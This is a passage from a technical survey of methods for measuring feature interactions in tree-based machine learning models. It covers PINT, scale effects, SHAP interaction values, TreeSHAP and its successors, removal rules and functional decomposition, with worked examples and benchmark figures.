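A ranking does not indicate where the true interactions end. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces a procedure called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection) to set a threshold for each input:

1. Measure how much an input's effect differs between cases, for instance by how far the curves described above are from parallel.
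2. Shuffle the target values among the cases, refit the model and measure this again. Repeat many times.
3. Select the input if its original value exceeds the 95th percentile of its values after shuffling.

Shuffling breaks every link between the inputs and the target but keeps the correlations among the inputs. The same refits are used for all inputs, so the procedure takes less computation than one that refits separately for each input. It identifies which inputs take part in interactions, but not which inputs they interact with.

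The paper tested PINT on $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_3$ is $x_2$ plus a little noise and a fourth input, $x_4$, is irrelevant. Because $x_3$ is nearly a copy of $x_2$, a model could replace part of the true interaction with one between $x_1$ and $x_3$. The fitted model was a support vector machine, which is smooth and has no trees, trained on 300 or 500 cases. Over 30 repetitions with 100 shuffles each, PINT always rejected $x_3$ and $x_4$. It selected $x_1$ and $x_2$ every time, except for a few misses with one of the three ways of measuring the effects. The H-statistic was above zero even for $x_4$, and it was high enough for $x_3$ that selecting or rejecting that input would have depended on an arbitrary threshold.

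*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* calls PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test, because shuffled data are only one of many kinds of data without interactions. Friedman and Popescu's bootstrap, by contrast, keeps the estimated main effects in its artificial data. PINT's false positive rate stays below the chosen level if a model is no more likely to produce large spurious interactions from real main effects than from shuffled targets. According to the paper, this condition should hold for most models because they have real effects to fit, but it gives an exception with strongly dependent inputs.

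Trees may be another exception. In the three-leaf example, the spurious interaction came from a real main effect that the tree captured on one side only, and doubling that effect would double the interaction. A shuffled target has no main effects to distort, so the threshold could be too low.

### Probability or log-odds

An interaction can also appear or disappear when the output changes scale. Many classifiers, including most boosted ones, add up their trees on the scale of log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and then convert the sum to a probability $p$. Suppose the log-odds are −4 when two inputs are both low, and each input adds 2 when it is high. The model is additive in log-odds but not in probability:

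| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high | Effect of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, $x_1$ low | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Log-odds, $x_1$ high | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability, $x_1$ low | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| Probability, $x_1$ high | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.381 |

If the inputs are independent and each is high half the time, the interaction accounts for 14 percent of the variance of the probability, so $H^2$ is 0.14. $H^2$ computed from the log-odds is 0. The interaction in probability depends on the starting level. If the log-odds started at −2 instead of −4, the three probabilities would be 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881, which are evenly spaced, so the interaction would disappear.

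Converting probabilities to log-odds can also create interactions. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 are additive, but in log-odds the second input adds 1.35 when the first is low and only 0.85 when it is high.

*Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (Lee, Sood and Craven, 2018) defines interactions on the scale of the model's output before any final conversion, such as from log-odds to probability. For a boosted classifier, this scale is the log-odds, so a sum of stumps has no interactions, just as in regression. A regression forest has no final conversion, so the scale is that of the average prediction. This choice fits the structure of the model, but a doctor who wants to know how two risk factors change a patient's probability of disease may prefer the probability scale.

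When two models work on different scales, one has to convert their predictions to a common scale before comparing their interactions. Liu and colleagues generated their yes-or-no outcomes from functions on the log-odds scale, some of which were additive. A random forest that averages probabilities needs interactions to reproduce even the additive functions, while a boosted model that adds log-odds does not.

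### Refits and equally accurate models

Even on a fixed scale, refitting the model on a new sample or with a different random seed can change the interactions. Models with similar accuracy can support conflicting explanations of the same data, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. As an extreme case, suppose the two inputs of the AND tree are always equal. A stump that splits on $x_1$ then makes the same predictions as the AND tree, but only the AND tree contains an interaction.

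A common response is to fit many models and average their importance scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some scores it is better to average the models' predictions and compute a single score from the result. One such score is LOCO (leave one covariate out), the rise in error after refitting the model without an input. Errors in the fitted models distort this score. Averaging the predictions reduces those errors, which averaging the scores does not do.

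For squared error, the error of the LOCO score from $B$ averaged models is approximately

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

times the error of the averaged scores, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' predictions. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore reduce the error by 45 percent. The result leaves out a remainder that shrinks as the sample grows. In simulations with random forests and neural networks, averaging the models also gave better estimates of SAGE, a score based on Shapley values. It made little difference for ordinary and conditional permutation importance, which evaluate the same fitted model before and after changing an input, so much of the model's error cancels.

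Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten LightGBM models had an average $R^2$ of 0.54, and their combined predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.62. In the combined model, LOCO scores were clearly positive for IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins whose levels are known to be lower in people with more body fat. When the researchers instead averaged the ten models' scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

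These results concern the importance of single inputs, but a similar calculation applies to the numerator of the H-statistic. The partial dependence of an averaged model is the average of the separate partial dependences, so chance interactions with opposite signs cancel. If ten models each contain an unrelated spurious interaction with variance $v$, the interaction in the averaged model has variance $v/10$. The average of their ten separate scores is still $v$, because nonnegative scores cannot cancel. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as an XOR that greedy splitting misses or a curve that every model fits with the same pair of correlated inputs.

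## SHAP interaction values, from 2018

The H-statistic and the Sobol′ indices describe a model over a whole dataset, so they do not explain why one patient has a high predicted risk. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a single prediction among the inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes SHAP values exactly for tree ensembles. It also introduced SHAP interaction values, which split each prediction into main effects and pairwise interactions.

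### Dividing one prediction

SHAP uses the same averaging over orders as the Shapley value for $R^2$, but applies it to a prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the inputs in the set $S$ have the values of the case in question and the other inputs are unknown. With no inputs known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's average prediction. With all of them known, $v$ is the prediction itself. The SHAP value of $x_j$ is the average change in $v$ when $x_j$ becomes known, over all orders in which the $n$ inputs could become known:

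$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $x_j$. The SHAP values of all inputs add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The AND tree's average output is 1/4. For a case with both inputs above 0.5, knowing either input raises the expected output to 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. So $x_1$ adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. Its SHAP value is the average of these, 3/8, and $x_2$ has the same value.

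Saabas's older method uses only the order in which the tree splits, so it gives 1/4 to $x_1$ and 1/2 to $x_2$. Lundberg and colleagues use two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough to show how this method can mislead. The first is an AND tree that outputs 80 instead of 1 and splits on fever first. The second adds 10 to that output whenever the patient has a cough, and splits on cough first. Cough matters more in the second tree, but for a patient with both symptoms its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. SHAP values have a property called consistency, which means that an input's SHAP value cannot fall if a change to the model increases what that input adds to $v$, whichever other inputs are known.

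They also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values.

### Separating the pair

A SHAP value of 3/8 still combines a main effect with part of an interaction. To separate them, one measures how much the effect of $x_j$ changes when $x_k$ becomes known:

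$$\Delta_{jk}(S) = v(S \cup \{j,k\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S \cup \{k\}) + v(S).$$

The Shapley interaction index, also from game theory, averages this quantity over the sets $S$ of other inputs. SHAP interaction values give half of the result to each input of the pair, and the main effect is what remains of the SHAP value after subtracting these halves:

$$\Phi_{jk} = \frac12 \sum_{S \not\ni j,k} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{jk}(S), \qquad \Phi_{jj} = \phi_j - \sum_{k \ne j} \Phi_{jk}.$$

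In the AND tree there are no other inputs, so $S$ is empty. With both inputs high, the interaction is $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$, or 1/8 for each input, which leaves main effects of $\tfrac38 - \tfrac18 = \tfrac14$. The baseline of 1/4, the two main effects and the interaction add up to the output of 1. These are the same numbers as in the functional decomposition, and the other quarters of the square agree with it too:

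| Inputs above 0.5 | Main effect of $x_1$ | Its half of the interaction | SHAP value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| $x_1$ only | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/8 |
| $x_2$ only | −1/4 | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| neither | −1/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 |

The usual global score for an input is its average absolute SHAP value over the data, since positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. For $x_1$ the score is 1/4, the same as it would be without the interaction, because the interaction enlarges the SHAP value in two quarters and partly cancels the main effect in the other two. Detecting the interaction requires averaging the absolute interaction values, which gives 1/4 for the pair.

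With three or more inputs, the main effects need more care. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, by Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), gives a general formula in which every interaction is shared equally among its inputs. For independent inputs, the SHAP value of $x_1$ therefore includes a third of any three-way term $f_{123}$. The interaction index, however, assigns half of that term to each of the three pairs, so $x_1$ receives a quarter of it through $x_2$ and another quarter through $x_3$. Subtracting both quarters from the third leaves

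$$\Phi_{11} = f_1 - \tfrac16 f_{123}.$$

The SHAP main effect is therefore the true main effect only if the model has no interactions among three or more inputs, as in an ensemble of depth-two trees.

### What it means for an input to be unknown

The definition of $v(S)$ leaves open how to average over the unknown inputs. There are three common rules:

- The observational rule averages the prediction over cases that share the known values: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
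- The interventional rule fixes the known inputs and draws the others from the data as if they were unrelated: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\setminus S})]$. This is partial dependence.
- The path-dependent rule is the tree shortcut for partial dependence, which weights the branches at splits on unknown inputs by their shares of the training cases.

With independent inputs, the three rules agree apart from sampling error. With correlated inputs they can disagree even about the sign of an interaction. Suppose again that each input of the AND tree is high half the time and that both are on the same side of 0.5 in 80 percent of cases. The average output is then 0.4, so for a case with both inputs high there is 0.6 to divide:

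| Rule | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Interventional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_1$ first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45, 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_2$ first | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15, 0.45 |

Under the observational rule, knowing that $x_1$ is high makes it likely that $x_2$ is high too, so the expected output is already 0.8. Learning $x_2$ then adds little, and the interaction is negative. The interventional rule does not use the correlation, so knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output only to 0.5.

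The main objection to the observational rule is that it credits inputs the model never uses. For example, a stump might output 1 when $x_1$ is high and ignore $x_2$. With the same correlated data, knowing that $x_2$ is high still raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. When both inputs are high, $x_2$ therefore gets a SHAP value of 0.15, and the pair gets an interaction of −0.3. A user interested in the data may want to know that $x_2$ is informative, but this doesn't explain how the model works. Conditional averages are also difficult to estimate when there are many inputs.

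The interventional rule assigns zero to any input the model does not use and to the interaction between any two inputs that do not interact in the model. But like partial dependence, it relies on combinations of input values that may never occur. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient with anemia but a normal hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood). Computation also takes longer because it requires a set of background cases to supply the replacement values.

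The path-dependent rule needs no background data, which helps to explain why it is the most widely used. Lundberg and colleagues present it as an estimate of the observational average, but in the example it matches the observational rule only for the input at the root and matches the interventional rule for the other input. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) point out in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the path-dependent rule can therefore give different explanations for equivalent trees. The last two rows of the table show this for SHAP values.

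Interaction values can also differ between models that compute the same function. The additive tree from the beginning splits on $x_1$ and then, on both sides, on $x_2$, with leaf values 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the correlated data, its path-dependent interaction is −0.3 when both inputs are high, while two stumps that add up to the same function have an interaction of 0. Consistency does not prevent this, because it applies to a fixed $v$, and under the path-dependent rule $v$ changes with the shape of the tree.

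### Exact values in polynomial time

The formula for a SHAP value sums over every subset of the $n$ inputs, so a direct calculation for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each takes time proportional to $TL2^n$. TreeSHAP avoids this by working leaf by leaf. Under the path-dependent rule, a leaf contributes its value times one factor for each input on its path, and other inputs have no effect. If an input on the path is known, its factor is 1 when the case passes all the tests on that input and 0 when it fails one. If the input is unknown, its factor is the share of training cases that took the branch toward the leaf.

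The Shapley weight of a subset depends only on its size, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each size instead of listing the subsets of inputs on a path. It updates these totals at every split on the way down the tree. At a leaf, it removes each input on the path in turn to find that input's contribution. In a tree of depth $D$, a path has at most $D$ inputs and each removal takes up to $D$ steps. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the total time is therefore proportional to $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

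For pairs, the algorithm runs twice for each input $x_k$, once with $x_k$ always known and once with $x_k$ always unknown. $\Phi_{jk}$ is half the difference between the two SHAP values of $x_j$. In the AND tree with both inputs high, $x_1$ adds 1/2 when $x_2$ is known and 1/4 when it is unknown, so $\Phi_{12}$ is 1/8. Repeating this for every input increases the running time to $TnLD^2$.

Methods that estimate the same quantities by sampling are much slower. For a kidney disease model with 333 inputs, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates would have taken almost two days of processor time for the SHAP values and more than three years for the interaction values. They also developed an exact algorithm for interventional SHAP values. It compares the case with each of $R$ background cases (they used 200) and takes time proportional to $TRL$.

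### Blood pressure, age and sex

The first application of SHAP interaction values used a health survey of 9,932 Americans, with records of who died over the next 20 years. Lundberg and colleagues trained 7,000 boosted trees of depth at most three to predict the logarithm of the hazard (the death rate at a given time). They plotted the SHAP value of systolic blood pressure for each person. People with the same blood pressure had quite different SHAP values, and high pressure added more to the predicted risk of younger people. Subtracting the interactions removed nearly all of this spread, most of which came from the interaction with age.

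The 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14,407 people and 79 inputs. A systolic pressure of 180 added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the log hazard, depending mainly on age. Men had a higher predicted risk than women throughout life, and the interaction between age and sex showed that the gap was widest at about 60. In the kidney disease model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high. The researchers took this as support for the idea that inflammation and high urea nitrogen together speed up the loss of kidney function.

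These patterns are medically plausible, but the true interactions are unknown, so the studies cannot show how accurate the values are. The interpretation also depends on the scale, because a smaller addition to an older person's log hazard can still mean more extra deaths, given the higher death rate at older ages. Since blood pressure tends to rise with age, part of the measured interaction may come from the path-dependent rule.

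### Interactions of any order

In 2024, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes exact interactions among any number of inputs. For each leaf, it stores the contributions of all subsets as a polynomial, with one coefficient for each subset size, and it combines these polynomials in a single pass through the tree. For interactions among $s$ inputs, the time for one case is proportional to

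$$TLD\binom{n-1}{s-1}.$$

With 20 inputs, computing interaction values for pairs takes about 19 times as long as computing SHAP values for single inputs, and computing them for triples takes about 171 times as long. On a credit dataset with 20 inputs, TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times as fast as a direct calculation. On the California housing dataset, which has only eight inputs, it was no faster.

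Adding higher-order terms changes the lower-order ones, because all the terms must still add up to the prediction. With three independent inputs, for example, the value for $x_1$ alone is $f_1 + \tfrac12 f_{12} + \tfrac12 f_{13} + \tfrac13 f_{123}$ in an explanation with only single inputs, $f_1 - \tfrac16 f_{123}$ in one that adds pairs, and $f_1$ in one that adds the triple as well. Anyone comparing two explanations therefore needs to know the highest order in each.

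Muschalik and colleagues show the effect for one area in the housing data. When they explained the prediction with single inputs only, both longitude and latitude raised the predicted price. Once they included pairs, most of latitude's contribution moved into its interaction with longitude, so the prediction depended on the location and not on how far north it was. In a model of bicycle rentals, the prediction for seven in the evening on a day off included a negative interaction between the hour and the type of day. For one credit applicant, interactions became small at order five and almost disappeared at orders six and seven.

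### Averaging over a probability

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the running totals for subset sizes with a simple integral. Suppose that each input outside the set of interest is known with probability $p$, independently of the others. Averaging the interaction first over these random subsets and then over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index. For a single leaf, the result is

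$$I_S = r \prod_{j \in S}(q_j - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \notin S}\big(1 + p\,(q_j - 1)\big)\,dp,$$

where the second product covers the other inputs on the path and $r$ is the leaf's contribution when every input is unknown. Learning $x_j$ multiplies that contribution by $q_j$, which is 0 if the case fails a test on $x_j$.

Only one leaf of the AND tree has a nonzero value. Its contribution is 1/4 when both inputs are unknown and doubles for each input known to be high, so $r = 1/4$ and $q_1 = q_2 = 2$. For $x_1$ alone, the formula gives $\tfrac14\int_0^1(1+p)\,dp = \tfrac38$, which is its SHAP value. For the pair, no other inputs remain on the path, and the formula gives 1/4.

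The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. The algorithm always uses eight points, which is enough for exact SHAP values if no path contains more than 16 different inputs, and for exact interaction values if no path contains more than 17. On longer paths, the error was smaller than single-precision rounding error. In tests on trees deeper than 32 levels, TreeSHAP became numerically unstable, while the new method remained stable.

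For pairs, the time is proportional to the number of nodes times the largest number of different inputs on a path. The total number of inputs no longer appears as a factor, which helps most when a dataset has many inputs but each path uses only a few of them. Wettenstein and colleagues timed the method on 12 XGBoost models. On an ordinary processor, it computed SHAP values 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP. The gains were larger for pairs:

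| Model | Inputs | TreeSHAP, pairs for 100 cases | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, large | 8 | 59.6 s | 15.7 s |
| Adult income, large | 14 | 32.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Forest cover type, large | 54 | 2.84 s | 0.05 s |
| Fashion-MNIST images, large | 784 | more than 600 s | 12.9 s |

On graphics processors, the method was faster for pairs on eight of the 11 models used for comparison and slower on the other three. It was 19 to 26 times as fast as TreeSHAP-IQ for triples, and about 1,200 times as fast for interactions among six inputs. XGBoost's developers have merged the version for ordinary processors into the library, where it replaces TreeSHAP. The new method still uses the path-dependent rule, so it produces the same values, which depend just as much on the shape of the trees.

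### The same interaction value for different behavior

Even an exact interaction value may not show how an input acts. In the AND tree, a case with $x_1$ high and $x_2$ low has an interaction of −1/4 because the low $x_2$ prevents $x_1$ from having any effect. In a tree that outputs 1 when at least one input is high, a case with both inputs high also has an interaction of −1/4, but because either input alone would have been enough to produce the 1.

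To distinguish such cases, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, August 2026) proposes localized CBFI (case-based feature importance). It draws background cases and compares two effects of an input. The standalone effect is the average change in the background cases' predictions when they are given the explained case's value of the input. The in-context effect is the average change in the explained case's prediction when its own value of the input replaces a background value. The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. In the AND tree with both inputs high, $x_1$ has a standalone effect of 1/4, an in-context effect of 1/2 and an interaction of 1/4. Each input's in-context effect includes the whole interaction, so unlike SHAP values, these effects do not add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

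The method also measures the effect of all the other inputs together, and uses it to label how the input acts. An input is "gated" if the others switch its effect off, and "redundant" if they already supply that effect. The other labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed. Oh tested five of them, all except inactive, on simple functions for which the correct label was known, and tried to recover the same labels from TreeSHAP interaction values. The table gives the share of correct labels:

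| Information used | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP main effect and interaction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus the SHAP values of all other inputs | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| The same as the first row, plus the sign of the partner's main effect | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Localized CBFI | 0.86 | 0.88 |

TreeSHAP's main effect and interaction alone never separated gated from redundant inputs. The other SHAP values contain most of the missing information, so assigning the labels does not require a new way of measuring interactions. But the best result required knowing which input was the partner, and a user would have to find that out first.

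TreeSHAP interaction values and k-SII, which here applies the Shapley interaction index with the interventional rule, found the interacting pairs at least as well as localized CBFI. Oh used seven functions of eight inputs with known interactions and, for each case, counted how many of the $k$ true pairs were among the $k$ highest-scoring pairs. On random forests, the average share was 89 percent for localized CBFI, 91 percent for TreeSHAP and 94 percent for k-SII. On XGBoost models, the shares were 91, 91 and 94 percent, in the same order. TreeSHAP took 0.01 seconds per case on XGBoost, and the other two took about 0.2 seconds. On a purely additive function, all three methods reported small interactions in the fitted tree models. Localized CBFI and k-SII reported none when Oh applied them to the function itself, so the models had learned these interactions in training.

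After averaging over cases, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every function. The H-statistic also ranked them first for random forests, but on XGBoost it placed only 54 percent of the true pairs at the top. Drawing replacement values from similar cases, which approximates the observational rule, made localized CBFI less accurate at finding the true pair when two inputs were correlated.

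Oh also applied the method to a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. Among the smokers in a sample of 50 people, smoking had a standalone effect of about \$18,800. On average, its interaction with the other inputs added another \$7,200 for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more and removed \$8,800 for the other smokers. The first average is based on only seven people, but smoking and body mass index also had by far the strongest interaction in the model according to the pairwise scores.

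## One decomposition behind partial dependence and SHAP, 2022 to 2023

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, showed that partial dependence and SHAP values are sums of the same components. Under one rule for separating main effects from interactions, every model has a unique set of components. The partial dependence on an input is then its main effect plus a constant. The input's interventional SHAP value is its main effect plus half of each pairwise interaction that involves it, a third of each such three-way interaction, and so on.

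### Marginal identification

When inputs are independent, the usual decomposition requires each term to average to zero over each of its own inputs. Hiabu and colleagues instead put a condition on groups of terms, which they call marginal identification. Let $m$ be the model, $m_T$ its component for the set of inputs $T$, and $p_S$ the joint distribution of the inputs in $S$. Then for every set $S$,

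$$\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \int m_T(x_T)\,p_S(x_S)\,dx_S = 0.$$

The sum covers every component that involves at least one input in $S$. Averaging the model over the inputs in $S$ therefore removes exactly these components and leaves the others unchanged. But averaging over some inputs gives the partial dependence on the rest, so the partial dependence $F_S$ is the sum of the components for $S$ and all its subsets. Solving for the components gives an alternating sum:

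$$m_S(x_S) = \sum_{V \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|V|}\,F_V(x_V).$$

For one input this is $F_j - F_\emptyset$, where $F_\emptyset$ is the average prediction. For a pair it is $F_{jk} - F_j - F_k + F_\emptyset$, which, apart from a constant, is the function in the numerator of the H-statistic.

With independent inputs, these are the familiar terms of the functional decomposition. With correlated inputs, single components need not average to zero. The table shows the AND tree when each input is high half the time and both are on the same side of 0.5 in 80 percent of cases:

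| Inputs above 0.5 | Share of cases | Constant | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_{12}$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The main effect of $x_1$ averages −0.15. At either value of $x_2$, the interaction averages 0.15 over $x_1$, so the two cancel as the rule requires.

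The SHAP value follows from the way it averages over orders. A component contributes to the expected prediction only once all its inputs are known, and each of those inputs is equally likely to be the last. Each therefore receives an equal share:

$$\phi_j = m_j + \tfrac12\sum_k m_{jk} + \tfrac13\sum_{k<l} m_{jkl} + \cdots$$

When both inputs of the AND tree are high, this gives $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$ for each, the interventional SHAP value found earlier.

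### A SHAP value of zero for an input that matters

Adding the shares together can hide an effect. Hiabu and colleagues use the function $m = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. The average of $m$ is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and the partial dependence on $x_1$ is simply $x_1$. The components are therefore

$$m_\emptyset = 0.6, \quad m_1 = x_1 - 0.6, \quad m_2 = x_2 - 0.6, \quad m_{12} = 2x_1x_2 + 0.6.$$

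For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and the interaction is $-1.4 + 0.6 = -0.8$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is the main effect plus half the interaction, which is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. Yet $x_1$ matters for this case, since changing it from 1 to 0 would raise the prediction from −1.1 to −0.7.

Plotting the SHAP values of $x_1$ for many cases would show that the input has an effect, but the value for this case would still be misleading. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that when inputs are correlated, a local explanation is meaningful only if it specifies all the interactions. The cancellation can also occur when inputs are independent. The SHAP value of $x_1$ would then be $x_1 + x_1x_2$, which is zero whenever $x_2 = -1$. SHAP interaction values would also show the problem here, because this function has only pairwise interactions.

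### Each way of removing inputs has its own decomposition

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved a more general correspondence between removal rules, which are ways of computing $v(S)$, and decompositions of the model. The alternating sum turns $v$ into a decomposition for any removal rule that uses only the values of the inputs in $S$ and returns the prediction when all inputs are known. Conversely, any decomposition defines a removal rule, in which $v(S)$ is the sum of the components for $S$ and its subsets. Choosing how to treat unknown inputs is therefore the same as choosing a decomposition, and marginal identification is the choice that matches the interventional rule.

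The observational rule, which averages over cases that share the known values, gives different components. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, note that these are functional ANOVA effects if the inputs are independent. A formula from Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, shows how correlation changes them. For the function $x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.3, marginal identification returns the main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no interaction. The observational rule returns main effects of $1.3x_1$ and $1.3x_2$ and an interaction of $-0.3(x_1 + x_2)$, although the function is a plain sum.

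Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the interventional rule avoids this however strongly the inputs are correlated. Under that rule, if a model has no interactions among more than $n$ inputs, its SHAP interaction values up to order $n$ equal its components. They could guarantee the same result for the observational rule only when the inputs are independent.

However, high-order components are hard to estimate. The same paper estimated the averages for checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among $k$ inputs, from 100 to 1,000,000 samples. With too few samples, spurious lower-order effects appeared. These vanished with more data when $k$ was 3. When $k$ was 7, the interaction was easy to detect, but measuring it precisely would have required an impractical number of samples.

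### A score for each component

The average absolute SHAP value adds up an input's components before taking absolute values, so positive and negative components can cancel within each case. Hiabu and colleagues instead score each component by its average absolute value, $E|m_S(X_S)|$. For a single score per input, they suggest dividing each component's score by the number of inputs it involves, then adding up the results for all components that include the input.

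One of their test functions is $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$. The arithmetic is simplest if the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The four components then have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the inputs score as follows:

| Input | Average absolute SHAP value | Sum of its shares of component sizes |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| $x_3$ | 1.08 | 2.17 |
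| $x_4$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Cancellation halves the score of $x_3$ and puts $x_2$ below $x_1$. In the XGBoost model that Hiabu and colleagues fitted to this function, $x_1$ and $x_3$ likewise had about equal SHAP importance, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ had less. The component scores also showed that $x_1$ has only a main effect, $x_2$ and $x_4$ have only interaction effects, and $x_3$ has both.

They found a similar case in bicycle rental data. Whether a day was a working day had no main effect, so its partial dependence plot would be flat. But it interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, people rented more bicycles in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. A three-way component showed that the interaction between hour and temperature was stronger on days off. SHAP interaction values don't go beyond pairs of features, so they would have spread this component over the lower-order terms.

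Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that no theoretical principle yet singles out the component scores, whereas one does for additive importance measures. Estimation errors also inflate the scores, because absolute values cannot cancel.

The scores describe the fitted model, and another model of the same data may use the inputs differently. PlantedML's *glex*, an R package that implements the method, includes an example in which models trained on 26 cars predict fuel economy. Averaged over six other cars, the largest component in an XGBoost model is the main effect of horsepower, at 1.60 miles per gallon, while the main effect of weight is 0.50. In a random planted forest, a tree ensemble that Hiabu and colleagues designed for such decompositions, weight ranks first at 1.49 and horsepower third at 1.10.

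*Package 'glex'*, the current manual by Wright, Meyer and colleagues, documents added support for random forests from the R package ranger and a new score based on the average squared component. This score gives more weight to components that are large for a few cases and zero for the rest. The manual also warns of interactions created by how the data are coded. XGBoost users often replace a category such as season with several 0/1 columns, and the decomposition then includes interactions between those columns. The package can merge the columns back into one input without changing the total.

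### Working tree by tree

The alternating sum needs a partial dependence function for every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input. But an ensemble is a sum of trees, so one can decompose each tree separately and add up the results. Hiabu and colleagues give an example with two trees, one that splits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and another on $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. Treating the ensemble as one function of five inputs requires $2^5 - 1 = 31$ averages, while treating the trees separately requires $(2^2-1) + (2^3-1) = 10$, none of them over more than three inputs. For pairwise interactions, the method took about as long as the TreeSHAP implementation in XGBoost. The work still grows exponentially with the number of inputs per tree, which is a problem for deep trees that use many inputs.

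Another limitation of the 2023 algorithm for XGBoost was that it used the path-dependent shortcut, so with correlated inputs its components could depend on the shape of the trees. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) replaced the shortcut with an algorithm called FastPD. For each leaf and each subset of the inputs on its path, FastPD counts the background cases that would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its splits on that subset. From these counts, it can compute any partial dependence function exactly for the background sample. It can also reuse them for every case it explains, instead of comparing each case with the whole background sample. With 8,000 background cases and 8,000 cases to explain, FastPD took 1.26 seconds and interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds.

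The correction often matters. When Liu and colleagues compared the scores of the leading components on 96 benchmark datasets, the shortcut's scores differed from FastPD's by more than 30 percent in 33 of them. FastPD with a random sample of 100 background cases differed that much in nine. In a model predicting who earns more than \$50,000 a year, FastPD showed that being of prime working age raised the prediction slightly more for husbands than for wives, while the shortcut showed no such interaction. PlantedML dropped the shortcut as the default in version 0.4.0 of glex and adopted FastPD in version 0.4.1.

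### Removing a protected attribute

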